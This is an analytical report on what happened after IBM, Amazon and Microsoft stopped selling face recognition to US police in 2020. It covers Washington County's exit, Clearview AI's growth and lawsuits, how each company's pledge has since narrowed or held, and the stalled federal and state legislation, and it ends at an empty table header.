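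The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, is the only police agency known to have lost its supply of face recognition when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling to police in June 2020, so the replacement rate depends on what the sheriff did next.

The Washington County Sheriff's Office announced on 10 June, the day of Amazon's notice, that it was ending its face recognition programme. It wrote that "we could solicit another facial recognition provider", but decided that stopping would better match the community's values. It also mentioned the lack of state and federal regulation and the worries of local communities of colour. The statement was still on its website a year and a half later, and no replacement is known.

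The known replacement rate is therefore zero, and the net reduction is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 agency, or roughly 1,000 searches a year. If deputies had quietly sent a fifth of those searches to another agency with its own system, the rate would be 0.2 and the net reduction about 800 searches a year. There is no evidence that this happened in Washington County, but it is possible. When BuzzFeed News contacted agencies whose staff had apparently used Clearview, a significant number admitted that employees had done so without their superiors' knowledge, according to Biometric Update.

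The reduction was real but tiny compared with the market. Georgetown estimated in 2016 that at least one in four state and local police departments had access to face recognition. The country has about 18,000 agencies, so that would be about 4,500 with access, and one agency is about 0.02% of those.

One county also can't show what police generally do when a supplier leaves. Washington County lost its supplier at the height of the protests and chose not to look for another. Detroit's police faced public anger over wrongful arrests in the same year, and the city paid to keep their system. A Detroit official told the council that the city would own the software even without a new contract, comparing it to a phone that no longer gets upgrades. A councillor who opposed the deal replied that software needs updates. Both had a point, but DataWorks Plus could not have shut down Detroit's system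 overnight, as Amazon could with Rekognition, which ran on Amazon's own servers.

LexisNexis also ran a service that it could disable, and its refusal removed far more than Amazon's. About 80% of the 84 Colorado agencies, or roughly 67, had used the face-matching feature regularly. A commander in Lakewood, one of the cities affected, told Governing that it had been useful for identifying people who refused to give their names. Police could still ask the state's motor vehicle department to run a search, but they had done so only 227 times in about four years, and the department's system found no likely match in three quarters of cases. This was a poor substitute, so the replacement rate was probably well below 1 at first. By 2024, according to Biometric Update, Colorado police were preparing to bring back face matching in Lumen, now running on Rank One's algorithm. The refusal, which drew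 hardly any attention outside Colorado, had delayed the use of the technology by about four years.

The formula counts agencies or searches but does not measure how much harm each one does. Washington County searched about 300,000 booking photographs. Clearview had gathered about 3 billion pictures from the internet, roughly 10,000 times as many. If the county had switched to Clearview and run the same number of searches, its replacement rate would have been 1 and its net reduction zero, but its deputies could have searched for almost anyone, including people the police had never arrested. A refusal can therefore increase harm without increasing the number of searches, if it pushes customers towards a more intrusive product. Brad Smith's warning about leaving the market to less scrupulous companies is most plausible when applied to this kind of harm, though what happened in Washington County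 did not support it.

### What a large company's exit can still do

Counting only existing customers could miss most of the value of a refusal, because a well-known company lends respectability to whatever it sells and takes some of that away when it stops selling. The best evidence comes from Washington County, where the sheriff's office ended its programme even though Amazon had asked for only a one-year pause, which the sheriff could have waited out. The first sentence of the office's statement gave concerns from "our technology provider Amazon" as a reason, alongside those of the community. The office did not have to mention Amazon, though it is hard to tell how much the company's view counted when protests were filling the streets.

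LexisNexis set a condition much like Microsoft's a month later. It may have been imitating Microsoft, or its lawyers may have reached the same conclusion independently. Detroit's council renewed its face recognition contract after all three companies had withdrawn, which is evidence against a strong effect on legitimacy.

Amazon also withheld a very cheap product. Its service needed no major equipment, and Washington County had it running within weeks. Mary Bruington, who ran the county's public defender's office, worried that the low price would tempt police to experiment with something they might not understand. Low prices also encourage police to run searches for trivial offences. The Daily Herald reported that deputies used the system to find a woman who had walked out of a hardware store with an $11.99 tank of welding gas. A small department that would pay Amazon $7 a month might never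 pay an integrator $110,000 a year, so the replacement rate for such customers could be quite low.

The record before 2020 gives this argument little support, though it is reasonable as a claim about the future. Rekognition had been on sale since 2016, but Garvie had found only two agencies that had tried it. Amazon could not undercut Clearview on price, because Clearview was offering free trials.

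The refusals may have mattered most to legislators. Within weeks, Boston had banned city use of face recognition, and Democrats in Congress had introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using it. But San Francisco had passed its ban a year before the refusals, and the Williams case, which became public around the time of Boston's vote, may also have influenced that vote. The refusals could even have reduced the pressure for a law by making the problem look solved. Spivack warned that technology companies were lobbying for bills that seemed strict but would do little to regulate police use of the technology.

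IBM, Amazon and Microsoft still belonged, along with NEC and Motorola Solutions, to the IJIS Institute, a trade group for companies that do business with law enforcement. In 2019 the institute and an association of police chiefs had published a 25-page catalogue of uses for face recognition. One suggestion was a body camera that alerts an officer when the person in front of them looks like someone on a wanted list.

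## Clearview AI before and after the withdrawals

Clearview AI has grown a great deal since June 2020, but it is unclear whether the withdrawals by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft contributed. The New York startup was already spreading quickly through American police forces that spring, and its product was quite different from Amazon's Rekognition.

### A gallery scraped from the web

Amazon's customers had to supply their own galleries, as Washington County did with its booking photographs. Clearview sells access to a gallery it built from pictures on the public web.

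The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) explains how the system works. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, looks for pictures with faces in them and copies each one, along with the title, description and address of the page. Clearview keeps all of this indefinitely, so a photograph can stay in the gallery after its owner has taken it off the web. A neural network turns each face into a template of 512 numbers.

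A Clearview search works much like a search in other police systems, except that the officer also gets links to the pages the faces came from. Clearview told the Canadian regulators that it held no addresses or dates of birth, but the linked pages may well contain them.

An arson case in Philadelphia shows how useful the links can be. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the case. Investigators from ATF, the federal firearms and explosives bureau, uploaded video stills of someone suspected of burning a state police vehicle. One of the possible matches led to a social media profile, which placed its owner in the city that day and gave a mobile number. The investigators got a warrant for the phone's location records, which put the suspect at the scene, and the suspect confessed.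 GAO does not name the service, but Clearview was the only one of the four services covered by its audit that ATF used. A search of local mugshots could have identified this person only if the police had arrested them before.

Chicago's police used both kinds of product. A representative told BuzzFeed News that they searched their own mugshots first, through DataWorks Plus, and tried Clearview if that found no match. Small forces with no mugshot gallery of their own could use Clearview alone. Police in Mountain Brook, Alabama, a city of about 20,000 people, ran nearly 590 searches while testing it.

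Clearview also cost far more than Rekognition. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, put the price at about $2,000 a year per officer in an interview covered by Biometric Update's *Central position in biometrics and privacy debate “an honor,” Clearview AI CEO*. Chicago paid $49,875 for 30 people over two years, or about $830 a year each. Even at Chicago's lower rate, accounts for the roughly 150 Washington County officers who had used Rekognition would have cost about $125,000 a year, while the county paid Amazon monthly fees of about $84 a year in total.

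Searching a gallery of billions also requires much more accurate software. At Rekognition's error rate per comparison in the ACLU's 2018 test, one search of 3 billion photographs would return about 6,250 wrong faces. Clearview told police that its software was "100% accurate across all demographic groups", but it did not submit an algorithm to NIST's continuing tests until 2021. Sheri Oertel of the Washington Defender Association later objected that those tests did not cover dim, low-quality video from shop cameras.

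When Clearview returns the wrong person, that person could live anywhere. In 2022 a Louisiana sheriff's office relied on a wrong Clearview match to get an arrest warrant for a Black Georgia resident who had never been to Louisiana, according to a letter to the company from Senator Ed Markey (2023).

### Six hundred agencies or 2,400

In January 2020 Clearview told the New York Times that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its app in the past year, but declined to provide a list (extract in Schneier, 2020, *Clearview AI and Facial Recognition*). By May, Ton-That was claiming more than 2,400 police agencies. If both figures are counts of the same thing, Clearview had quadrupled its customers in four months.

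The figures of 600 and 2,400 agencies almost certainly measure different things. Company logs leaked to BuzzFeed News in February 2020 show that people at 2,228 organisations in 27 countries had run nearly 500,000 searches. A later analysis found 1,803 American public agencies in data that also ended that month. The number of agencies using Clearview can hardly have tripled from 600 in a few weeks. Clearview most likely first counted the agencies it was dealing with officially, and later counted any agency where at least one employee had an account. Biometric Update described the 2,400 as "service contracts", but this can't be right if the leaked logs are even roughly accurate, because most of the organisations in them were on free trials.

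Clearview's lawyer said the leaked information contained "numerous inaccuracies". BuzzFeed News checked it by contacting all 1,803 agencies. Most did not respond, 337 confirmed that employees had used or tested the software, and 210 denied it. The denials are not very reliable, since 69 public bodies at first denied using the software and then discovered that their employees had used it.

Journalists kept citing the figure of 2,400 agencies long after it was out of date. Ton-That had claimed 3,100 by March 2021, but PetaPixel's *Clearview AI Has Scraped More Than 30 Billion Photos from Social Media* still repeated the older figure when the gallery was ten times its 2020 size.

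### Growth from 2020 to 2026

Clearview is a private company and does not publish accounts, so the evidence of its growth comes from its own claims, leaks, audits and government contracts. Most of the image counts come from the company. Ton-That claimed 10 billion images in WIRED's *Clearview AI Has New Tools to Identify You in Photos*, and the company announced 20 billion in rAVe [PUBS]'s *Clearview AI Releases 2.0 Version of Facial Recognition Platform for Law Enforcement*. Defense One (2021) reported a count of just over 3 billion from a federal audit in June 2021, but that audit covered agencies' use only up to March 2020.

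| Date | Figure | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2019 | $50,000 exploratory contract with the US Air Force | Air Force |
| January 2020 | Over 3 billion images; over 600 agencies | Company claim |
| February 2020 | 2,228 organisations; nearly 500,000 searches | Leaked logs |
| May 2020 | Over 2,400 police agencies | Company claim |
| August 2020 | $224,000 contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | News report |
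| March 2021 | 3,100 agencies | Company claim |
| October 2021 | 10 billion images | Company claim |
| March 2022 | Over 20 billion images | Company claim |
| October 2019 to March 2022 | About 44,000 searches by six federal agencies | Federal audit |
| March 2023 | 30 billion images; nearly a million searches for US police | Company claims, to the BBC |
| Early 2025 | About $16 million in annual recurring revenue | Company claim, to Forbes |
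| September 2025 | $9.2 million contract with ICE | News report |
| October 2025 | "Tens of billions" of images | UK tribunal |
| September 2026 | Six accounts planned for the Bureau of Indian Affairs | Contracting notice |

The gallery has grown faster than anything else in the table, but its size is a poor measure of demand, because the crawler can add pictures whether or not anyone buys access. Revenue would be a better measure, but there is no reliable figure for 2020 to compare with the $16 million. At $2,000 each, $16 million would pay for 8,000 accounts, or fewer than three for each of the 3,100 agencies claimed in 2021. Many of those agencies were therefore probably paying for very few accounts or none.

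GAO's count of searches is a minimum. The leaked logs listed almost 7,500 searches by Customs and Border Protection up to February 2020, yet GAO recorded no use of Clearview by that agency from October 2019. The earlier federal audit also had gaps. BuzzFeed News' *A Government Watchdog May Have Missed Clearview AI Use* identified five agencies that appeared in the logs but had not told the auditors about Clearview.

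### How lawsuits left police as the main market

Clearview originally sold to private companies too. The leaked logs list more than 200 of them, including the department store chain Macy's, a paying customer that had run more than 6,000 searches. At the time, Ton-That was saying the tool was strictly for law enforcement.

Illinois law requires companies to get people's consent before collecting biometric data such as face templates. In early May 2020, facing a class action under that law, Clearview told a federal court that it was cancelling the accounts of all non-government customers and of anyone based in Illinois. It had therefore committed to serving only government customers about a month before IBM's letter.

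The ACLU also sued under the Illinois law that May, and the settlement two years later made much of this commitment binding. Clearview agreed never again to give most private companies or individuals in the United States access to its database. It also agreed not to sell access to state or local agencies in Illinois, including the police, until May 2027. According to Markey's letter, the settlement also stopped Clearview from giving officers free trials without their agency's approval. Clearview could still sell to federal agencies and to police in the other 49 states.

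In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement of the class action. Clearview had too little money to pay large damages, so it gave the people whose faces it had collected a 23% stake in the company. They will therefore receive more if Clearview sells more searches. The lawyers valued the stake at about $52 million, which implies that the whole company was worth about $225 million. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the settlement, partly because it would not stop Clearview from collecting more faces.

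Vermont's attorney general had sued Clearview separately. In December 2023 the judge refused to rule for the state on part of the case without a trial, and mentioned that the software had been used to investigate the Capitol riot and in Ukraine's war effort.

Foreign regulators were much tougher. In Canada, Clearview had opened 48 accounts, mostly free trials, and the national police were its only paying customer. Clearview left the country in July 2020 while regulators were still investigating. They concluded in February 2021 that it was carrying out mass surveillance without consent, and that December three provinces ordered it to comply with their recommendations (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Clearview AI ordered to comply with recommendations to stop collecting, sharing images*, 2021). In 2021, Australia's regulator also ordered it to stop collecting Australians' faces.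 Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, but a tribunal later held that British data protection law did not cover its work for foreign police and governments. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025, explaining in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) that collecting and sorting pictures automatically can count as monitoring people's behaviour, even if no human is watching them. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal, which was to decide whether the fine should stand. But in December 2025 Clearview got permission to take the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

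In early 2024 Ton-That said he had no plans to set up in Britain, Canada or Australia, and did not expect to enter the European market. Biometric Update's *Regulatory dust settles around Clearview, leaving one big facial recognition market* said the remaining market was American law enforcement, and that selling only to law enforcement kept Clearview outside most of the new state privacy laws. Ton-That said that sales to state and local agencies were growing quickly, and that federal sales were picking up as agencies finished writing their privacy and training policies.

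### Immigration enforcement and new management

ICE has been an important customer from early on. Its child exploitation unit began a paid pilot in June 2019, and the agency signed its $224,000 contract in August 2020. In 2023 officials told GAO that Homeland Security Investigations, which handles criminal cases, was the only part of ICE that had used Clearview for criminal investigations, and that ICE had not used it to enforce immigration law. However, ICE had told BuzzFeed News in 2020 that deportation officers occasionally used the software in training and on joint task forces.

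By early 2025 Ton-That had stepped down as chief executive. Hal Lambert, an early investor and Republican fundraiser, and Richard Schwartz, a co-founder, took over jointly. Lambert told Forbes that he saw opportunities under the new Trump administration. In September ICE awarded Clearview a $9.2 million contract, according to a Biometric Update report cited in Will (2026), *Interior to use facial recognition AI for missing and murdered persons*. That is about 41 times the value of the 2020 contract. The new contract's stated purposes were to identify victims and offenders in child exploitation cases and to investigate assaults on officers. Officers can be assaulted during immigration raids, so the second purpose brings the software closer to immigration enforcement than ICE's 2023 description suggested.

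In July 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on a leaked document listing the surveillance tools available throughout ICE. The extract that Cushing and Masnick give in *clearview* mentions face recognition apps, but not whether Clearview's is among them.

On 18 September 2026 the Interior Department said it intended to buy six Clearview accounts for the Bureau of Indian Affairs. At the 2020 price they would cost about $12,000 a year. Investigators would use them in cases of human trafficking, crimes against children, and missing and murdered Indigenous people. The bureau estimates that about 4,200 cases in the last group remain unsolved. It was already using the software months before the notice, according to *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026).

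Clearview features cases like these prominently in its publicity. Its *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) reports that an operation found 34 children and teenagers. The company is also working on tools with a much wider use. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes one that could follow a face search with automated research into a person's online identity, background and associates.

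### Whether the withdrawals helped Clearview

There is no known case of a police force turning to Clearview because it could no longer buy from IBM, Amazon or Microsoft.

Many of Clearview's customers started using it before the withdrawals, so the withdrawals can't explain why they did. GAO counted Clearview searches by six federal agencies. Five of them began using it between April and August 2019, and the FBI had run about 5,700 searches by February 2020. Pipitone reports in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* that police at Nashville's airport started in May 2020, just before the withdrawals.

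The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) is a useful case because Microsoft had been seeking its business since 2017. DEA staff started using Clearview in August 2019, when Microsoft was still free to sell to the agency, and stopped two years later. Officials told GAO that headquarters had not known because the staff were using free trials.

Much of Clearview's early growth came from those trials. From summer 2019 to February 2020, any officer could sign up without a superior's approval, and Clearview encouraged officers to test the app on friends and family. The company hoped that those who liked it would persuade their departments to pay, a method that software companies such as Slack and Dropbox also use.

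Clearview's growth seems to have slowed after the withdrawals, though it should have sped up if they had sent the company many new customers. By its own figures, Clearview gained 700 agencies between May 2020 and March 2021, or about 70 a month. If even half of the 1,803 agencies in the leaked data joined during the eight months of open sign-ups, it had previously been gaining more than 110 a month. The comparison is rough, because the figures may count different things and Clearview began asking for a superior's approval in March 2020. The approval requirement would have slowed new sign-ups even if more agencies were paying, so Clearview could still have gained revenue.

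Even a jump in June 2020 would have been hard to interpret, because the protests that led the large companies to withdraw also gave police more faces to identify. Miami police said they had used Clearview to find protesters who attacked officers or damaged property. But the US Park Police stopped using it in June after a pilot in April, and in November the Los Angeles police banned commercial face recognition after BuzzFeed News asked about their officers' searches.

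The attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 is a better documented cause of extra use. Ton-That told the New York Times that searches the next day were 26% above the usual weekday level. In *AI Insight Forum* (Ton-That, 2023), he told senators that the FBI and other agencies had used Clearview to identify many of the people who stormed the building. He also said that Ukraine had used it to identify Russian soldiers and the dead, and that it had helped a federal task force identify 311 missing and exploited children in three weeks. These accounts come from the company itself, but the uses they describe are at least plausible reasons for a police chief or a federal agency to buy.

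Amazon's pause left little for Clearview to replace in cases involving children, because Amazon had exempted the child protection group Thorn. GAO counted about 18,900 FBI searches on Thorn's service between October 2019 and March 2022, compared with about 15,600 on Clearview.

The withdrawals could still have helped Clearview indirectly. Amazon had pitched Rekognition to ICE in 2018, and if it had kept trying, it might have won some of the money that later went to Clearview. Losing three famous competitors may also have helped Clearview raise money or negotiate prices. Public records can't rule this out, but the two products were different enough that any such effect was probably small. When the Interior Department announced its plan to buy from Clearview in 2026, it gave other companies four days to show they could provide the same service.

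## What became of the pledges and of the law they waited for

None of the three companies is known to have withdrawn its pledge by late 2026, and Congress has not passed the national law Microsoft was waiting for. But the pledges have changed. Amazon's covers less than its announcement suggested, and Microsoft's covers some things Brad Smith never mentioned. IBM has taken a contract in Britain that includes face matching for the police.

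### Amazon's small print

Amazon's pause was due to end on 10 June 2021. About three weeks earlier the company extended it "until further notice", as Reuters reported in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*. Courthouse News reported that Amazon did not elaborate. The ACLU welcomed the extension but asked the Biden administration and legislatures to end police use entirely, whichever company sold the software.

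In 2020, Amazon explained its pause as time for Congress to write rules. The extension "until further notice" is not tied to legislation, so Amazon can resume sales at any time.

AWS's customer contract is more precise than either announcement. Its service terms dated 11 May 2026 describe a moratorium on the use of Rekognition's "face comparison feature by police departments in connection with criminal investigations". Police may still use the feature to identify or find missing people.

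This is much narrower than the pause on "police use" that Amazon announced in June 2020. It does not cover police work outside criminal investigations, or face analysis, which the original notice did not clearly include or exclude. The original exception was for "organizations like" the child protection group Thorn, whereas police departments can now search for missing people themselves.

Amazon made most of these changes almost immediately. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found that the terms archived on 24 June 2020 did not mention the moratorium, but those archived on 26 June included it with the limit to criminal investigations. Amazon had therefore put the narrower version in its contract about two weeks after the announcement. It used the same wording in its 2022 proxy statement to shareholders, where it listed the moratorium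 among its safeguards.

Just before the moratorium clause, the terms set rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on a match. An agency needs a warrant or some other independent review before it puts a particular person under sustained surveillance, unless there is a threat of death or serious harm. It must also tell the public how it uses face recognition.

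It is odd for a contract to regulate a use that the next clause suspends. Amazon may be keeping the rules for when the moratorium ends, or the moratorium may cover fewer agencies than the rules do. AWS defines a "law enforcement agency" as a government body that mainly investigates crimes, makes arrests and prosecutes, but it does not define "police department". If police departments are only one kind of law enforcement agency, the FBI could use face comparison now, under the rules. The terms link to an FBI statement as an example of good public disclosure, which hints at this reading but does not settle it.

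### The FBI and the Marshals Service

In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the department had added an FBI project called "Project Tyr" to its public inventory of AI uses. The project was in its "initiation" phase, and the FBI planned to adapt Rekognition to find images containing "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in material it had lawfully acquired.

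Amazon replied a day after the article appeared. It called any suggestion that it had relaxed the moratorium "false", and pointed out that Rekognition has many features that do not compare or analyse faces. The second point is fair because, as Computer Weekly explains, a customer looking for guns in a video uses a separate function from one looking for faces, and each function needs its own permission. An FBI team could therefore search seized footage for weapons without running a face search.

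But Amazon's statement did not answer Computer Weekly's most important questions: whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies, whether Amazon had blocked the FBI from the face functions, and whether local police could reach those functions through the FBI. The FBI declined to comment. The inventory entry does not show that Amazon broke its pledge, though the phrase "other identifying information" could include faces.

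Matt Cagle of the ACLU of Northern California said that giving the Justice Department a face recognition product would raise questions about whether Amazon had "engaged in deception". Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, objected that a company can decide for itself what its promise means. Her complaint is easier to support than Cagle's, because Amazon had been deciding what its own pledge meant since June 2020.

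A later plan by the US Marshals Service, which guards and transports federal prisoners, is a better test because it is entirely about faces. The Marshals were considering Rekognition for their prisoner records, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, which covers the Justice Department's 2025 AI inventory. The software would index the faces already on file and search each new prisoner's face against them to catch duplicate records. The project was not yet in use, and the department had left the section on managing its risks blank.

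The Marshals' plan involves face identification by a law enforcement agency. Amazon could still allow it under the current terms, because the Marshals might not count as a "police department" and record-keeping is not a criminal investigation. The June 2020 notice did not limit the moratorium to criminal investigations. FedScoop asked AWS whether the plan would break the moratorium, but AWS did not comment.

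Amazon has been clearer about police in other countries. Its executives say the moratorium applies worldwide, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Charles Forrest, a former employee who is suing the company in Britain, alleges that it sold Rekognition to British police anyway. Amazon denies letting police use the face comparison feature.

The pledge does not cover armies. In November 2026 the Guardian reported, from leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to run face recognition on Palestinians, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. The documents do not establish that Rekognition decided any particular arrest. AWS responded that it could not see its customers' workloads,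 according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*.

That answer is a problem for the police pledge too. If Amazon cannot see what its customers do with Rekognition, it has to rely on knowing who they are, and it could easily miss a police force that works through a contractor's account. The service terms let Amazon ask customers for information to check compliance, but it would need a reason to ask.

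### IBM and the Home Office

In August 2023 The Verge and the British newsroom Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract (about $70 million) with the Home Office, Britain's ministry for policing and immigration. IBM was to build a national platform for matching biometric records. According to the contract notice, the platform would start with fingerprints, then add face matching for immigration officials and finally for law enforcement, so only part of the money was for face matching.

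The platform is for one-to-many matching. In its September 2020 request for export limits, IBM had described this as the type of face recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

IBM denied any conflict with its 2020 letter. Its spokesperson said that the company no longer offered "general-purpose" face recognition and that the Home Office platform was not for mass surveillance. According to the spokesperson, the platform would help police and immigration officers identify suspects from a database, but it could not take in video and so could not pick faces out of a crowd.

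Arvind Krishna's letter did not distinguish between photograph search and live surveillance, although the difference is real and many people would accept only the first. IBM's defence depends on "general purpose", a phrase it had declined to explain in 2020. A system built to order for one ministry is not literally general-purpose software, which is the loophole Privacy International had warned about.

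IBM kept its pledge only on its own reading, which rules out very little police work and which few of the people who praised the company in June 2020 would have recognised. Large police systems are usually built or adapted for the customer, so IBM would have given up selling cheap off-the-shelf software but could still bid for the most valuable contracts. It may also have planned to use another firm's algorithm, as integrators do, which would fit with reports that it had stopped developing its own.

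### Microsoft's tighter terms

In June 2022 Microsoft restricted its product further. It announced that new customers would have to apply before using face recognition on its Azure cloud, and that existing customers had a year to get approval, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. It also said it would retire tools that guess a person's gender, age or emotional state. Buolamwini and Gebru had tested gender classification in 2017.

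Microsoft still lets anyone use the function that only detects whether a picture contains a face. For identification and one-to-one verification, it accepts only customers who work directly with its account teams, and they must choose their use from an approved list. Microsoft can later ask them to reconfirm that use. Amazon describes no comparable screening for Rekognition in its service terms.

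Microsoft's police ban is now part of its contract with customers. The Azure terms in force in September 2026 forbid a customer to use Microsoft's face recognition if the customer is a US police department or is "allowing use of such services by or for" one. The terms also cover resale, which Smith's promise did not. Customers must agree to the ban whenever they set up the Face service, and Microsoft can suspend them at once for breaking it.

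Microsoft has also extended the ban to newer products. Its Azure OpenAI Service gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. Some of these can interpret photographs, which might have given police a way around the restriction. In May 2024 Microsoft changed the service's rules to ban face recognition by or for US police. The first wording seemed to bar police from the whole service, and the company quickly corrected it. The rules also forbid police anywhere in the world to use live face recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. This covers body and dashboard cameras, which the California agency that Microsoft turned down before 2020 had wanted to use.

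Federal agencies are still the main omission. Microsoft's 2025 code of conduct for AI services bars face recognition for "a state or local police department in the United States". The Azure terms omit the words "state or local" but also do not mention federal agencies. So Microsoft never closed the gap it had left for the Drug Enforcement Administration. The code's ban on live recognition with mobile cameras applies to "any law enforcement", which should include federal officers, but a federal agency needs only Microsoft's approval to search a gallery of still photographs.

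| Company | Main change since June 2020 | How well the pledge has held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Contract for a British platform that includes police face matching | Kept only on a very narrow reading of "general purpose" |
| Amazon | No end date, but limited to face comparison in criminal investigations | Narrowed; no proven breach |
| Microsoft | Customers need approval and may not act for US police | Apparently kept for state and local police; federal agencies left out |

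These judgments rest on contracts, news reports and government inventories. Amazon and Microsoft publish their rules for customers but not their customer lists, so a breach could go unnoticed for years.

### The bill that nearly passed

The rules that Amazon expected from Congress were most likely to come through the Justice in Policing Act, the Democrats' police reform bill. The bill dealt with face recognition only in its rules on police cameras. It would have required uniformed federal officers to wear body cameras, barred live face recognition on those cameras, and restricted its use on the recordings.

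The bill would have done little about ordinary police searches of booking photographs. If it had passed, Microsoft would have had to decide whether such a limited law was "grounded in human rights".

The House passed the bill on 25 June 2020 by 236 votes to 181. The day before, Senate Democrats had blocked a weaker Republican reform bill. Republicans controlled the Senate, which never voted on the House bill. In March 2021 the House passed a new version, now named after George Floyd, by 220 to 212. The bill needed 60 votes in the evenly split Senate, so its backers tried to negotiate a compromise with the Republican senator Tim Scott. The talks collapsed that September.

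The negotiators had disagreed mostly about officers' legal liability for misconduct, including qualified immunity. Face recognition was a side issue and had almost nothing to do with the failure of the law Amazon had been hoping for.

### The Moratorium Act

On the day the House first passed the police reform bill, other Democrats introduced a much stronger measure, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. Its sponsors were Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley (Vanian, 2020, *New bill would bar federal agencies from using facial-recognition technology*). It would have indefinitely barred federal agencies from using face recognition.

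Congress cannot simply order local police to stop using a technology, so the bill would have required state and local police to adopt a similar ban to receive certain federal grants, known as Byrne grants. A campaign group's press release, Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020), presented this as an effective ban throughout the country. That overstated the bill's reach, because a force could keep the software by giving up the grant. The grant would probably be worth more than the software to a small department with a cheap system, but a big city might decide otherwise.

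The bill failed to advance (Biometric Update, *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*). Its sponsors reintroduced it in June 2021 (Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, *Jayapal and Lawmakers Introduce Bicameral Legislation*, 2021) and again in March 2023 (Jayapal's office, *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use*, 2023). In February 2026 several of them proposed a narrower bill that would stop only ICE and Customs and Border Protection from acquiring and using the technology, and would make both agencies delete the data they had collected for it (Jayapal's office, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026).

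The full Moratorium Act came back in September 2026. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- Federal agencies could not use systems that identify people by face, voice, gait or other lasting physical traits, and could not spend federal money on them.
- Only a later act of Congress could lift the ban.
- Courts could not admit information that an agency had collected in breach of it.
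- People whose data an agency had used unlawfully could sue, and state attorneys general could enforce the law.
- Some federal grants to states and cities, including police grants, would depend on their adopting similar moratoriums.

The sponsors now talk mainly about immigration enforcement, particularly a face recognition app that ICE and border officers use on their phones. They still argue that the software can be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify some groups than white men. That figure is similar to the widest gaps in NIST's 2019 tests, which are out of date, but the sponsors' objection to surveillance does not depend on the error rates.

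The bill has little chance in the current Congress. Republicans control both chambers, and the four senators and nine House members IANS names as sponsors or cosponsors are all Democrats. Meanwhile, federal use is growing. The FBI listed 50 uses of AI in the Justice Department's inventory for 2025, up from 19 a year earlier, and FedScoop reported that face recognition was among them.

### Washington State and the fear of weak rules

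Microsoft had already gotten roughly the law it wanted in its home state, Washington. Governor Jay Inslee signed it on 31 March 2020, ten weeks before Smith announced the pledge. Joe Nguyen, the state senator who wrote the law, was also a program manager at Microsoft.

The law lets state and local agencies use face recognition under conditions. An agency must publish a report on what the system does and take public comments. Staff must be trained, and a person must review any decision with serious legal effects. Police need a warrant for ongoing surveillance or live identification, except in an emergency or in some searches for missing people. Vendors must let outsiders test their software for accuracy and bias, which Smith had asked for since 2018.

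Smith praised the law as a model. The ACLU's Washington branch had opposed it and wanted a moratorium instead, arguing that the bill would give official approval to a technology that communities had never agreed to. Both sides had a point, because the law is far stricter than having no rules but still allows a detective who follows its procedures to search a suspect's face without a warrant.

Microsoft made its pledge conditional on a *national* law, so even in Washington State, police could not use its software. In its notice to Face customers, Microsoft now describes the pledge as lasting until "strong regulation, grounded in human rights, has been enacted", without specifying that the regulation must be national. Microsoft could argue from this that a good state law is enough to allow sales in that state. It has not done so, and the Azure terms still exclude every US police department.

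Campaigners worried that Congress might pass a law like Washington State's and override stricter local rules. Federal law prevails over conflicting state and local law, so a permissive federal statute could in principle cancel a city's ban. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future argued in June 2020 that Amazon was calling for regulation because it wanted its own lawyers to help write it.

How easily Congress could override a local ban depends on whom the ban restricts. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot dictate what laws a state may pass, and that it can override state law only by regulating private parties. Congress would therefore have trouble forcing San Francisco to let its own police use face recognition. It could much more easily overturn a rule on businesses, like the one in Portland, Oregon. State legislatures are a bigger threat to city police bans,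 since they can generally overrule their cities.

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their laws on AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The Moratorium Act, by contrast, would expressly let states and cities make their own rules.

### What states and cities did

Congress has not passed a law, so the rules for American police depend on where they work. By the end of 2024, about fifteen states limited police use of face recognition in some way. The table lists some of the main laws passed since the pledges.

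| Place | Year | Main rule | Later change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
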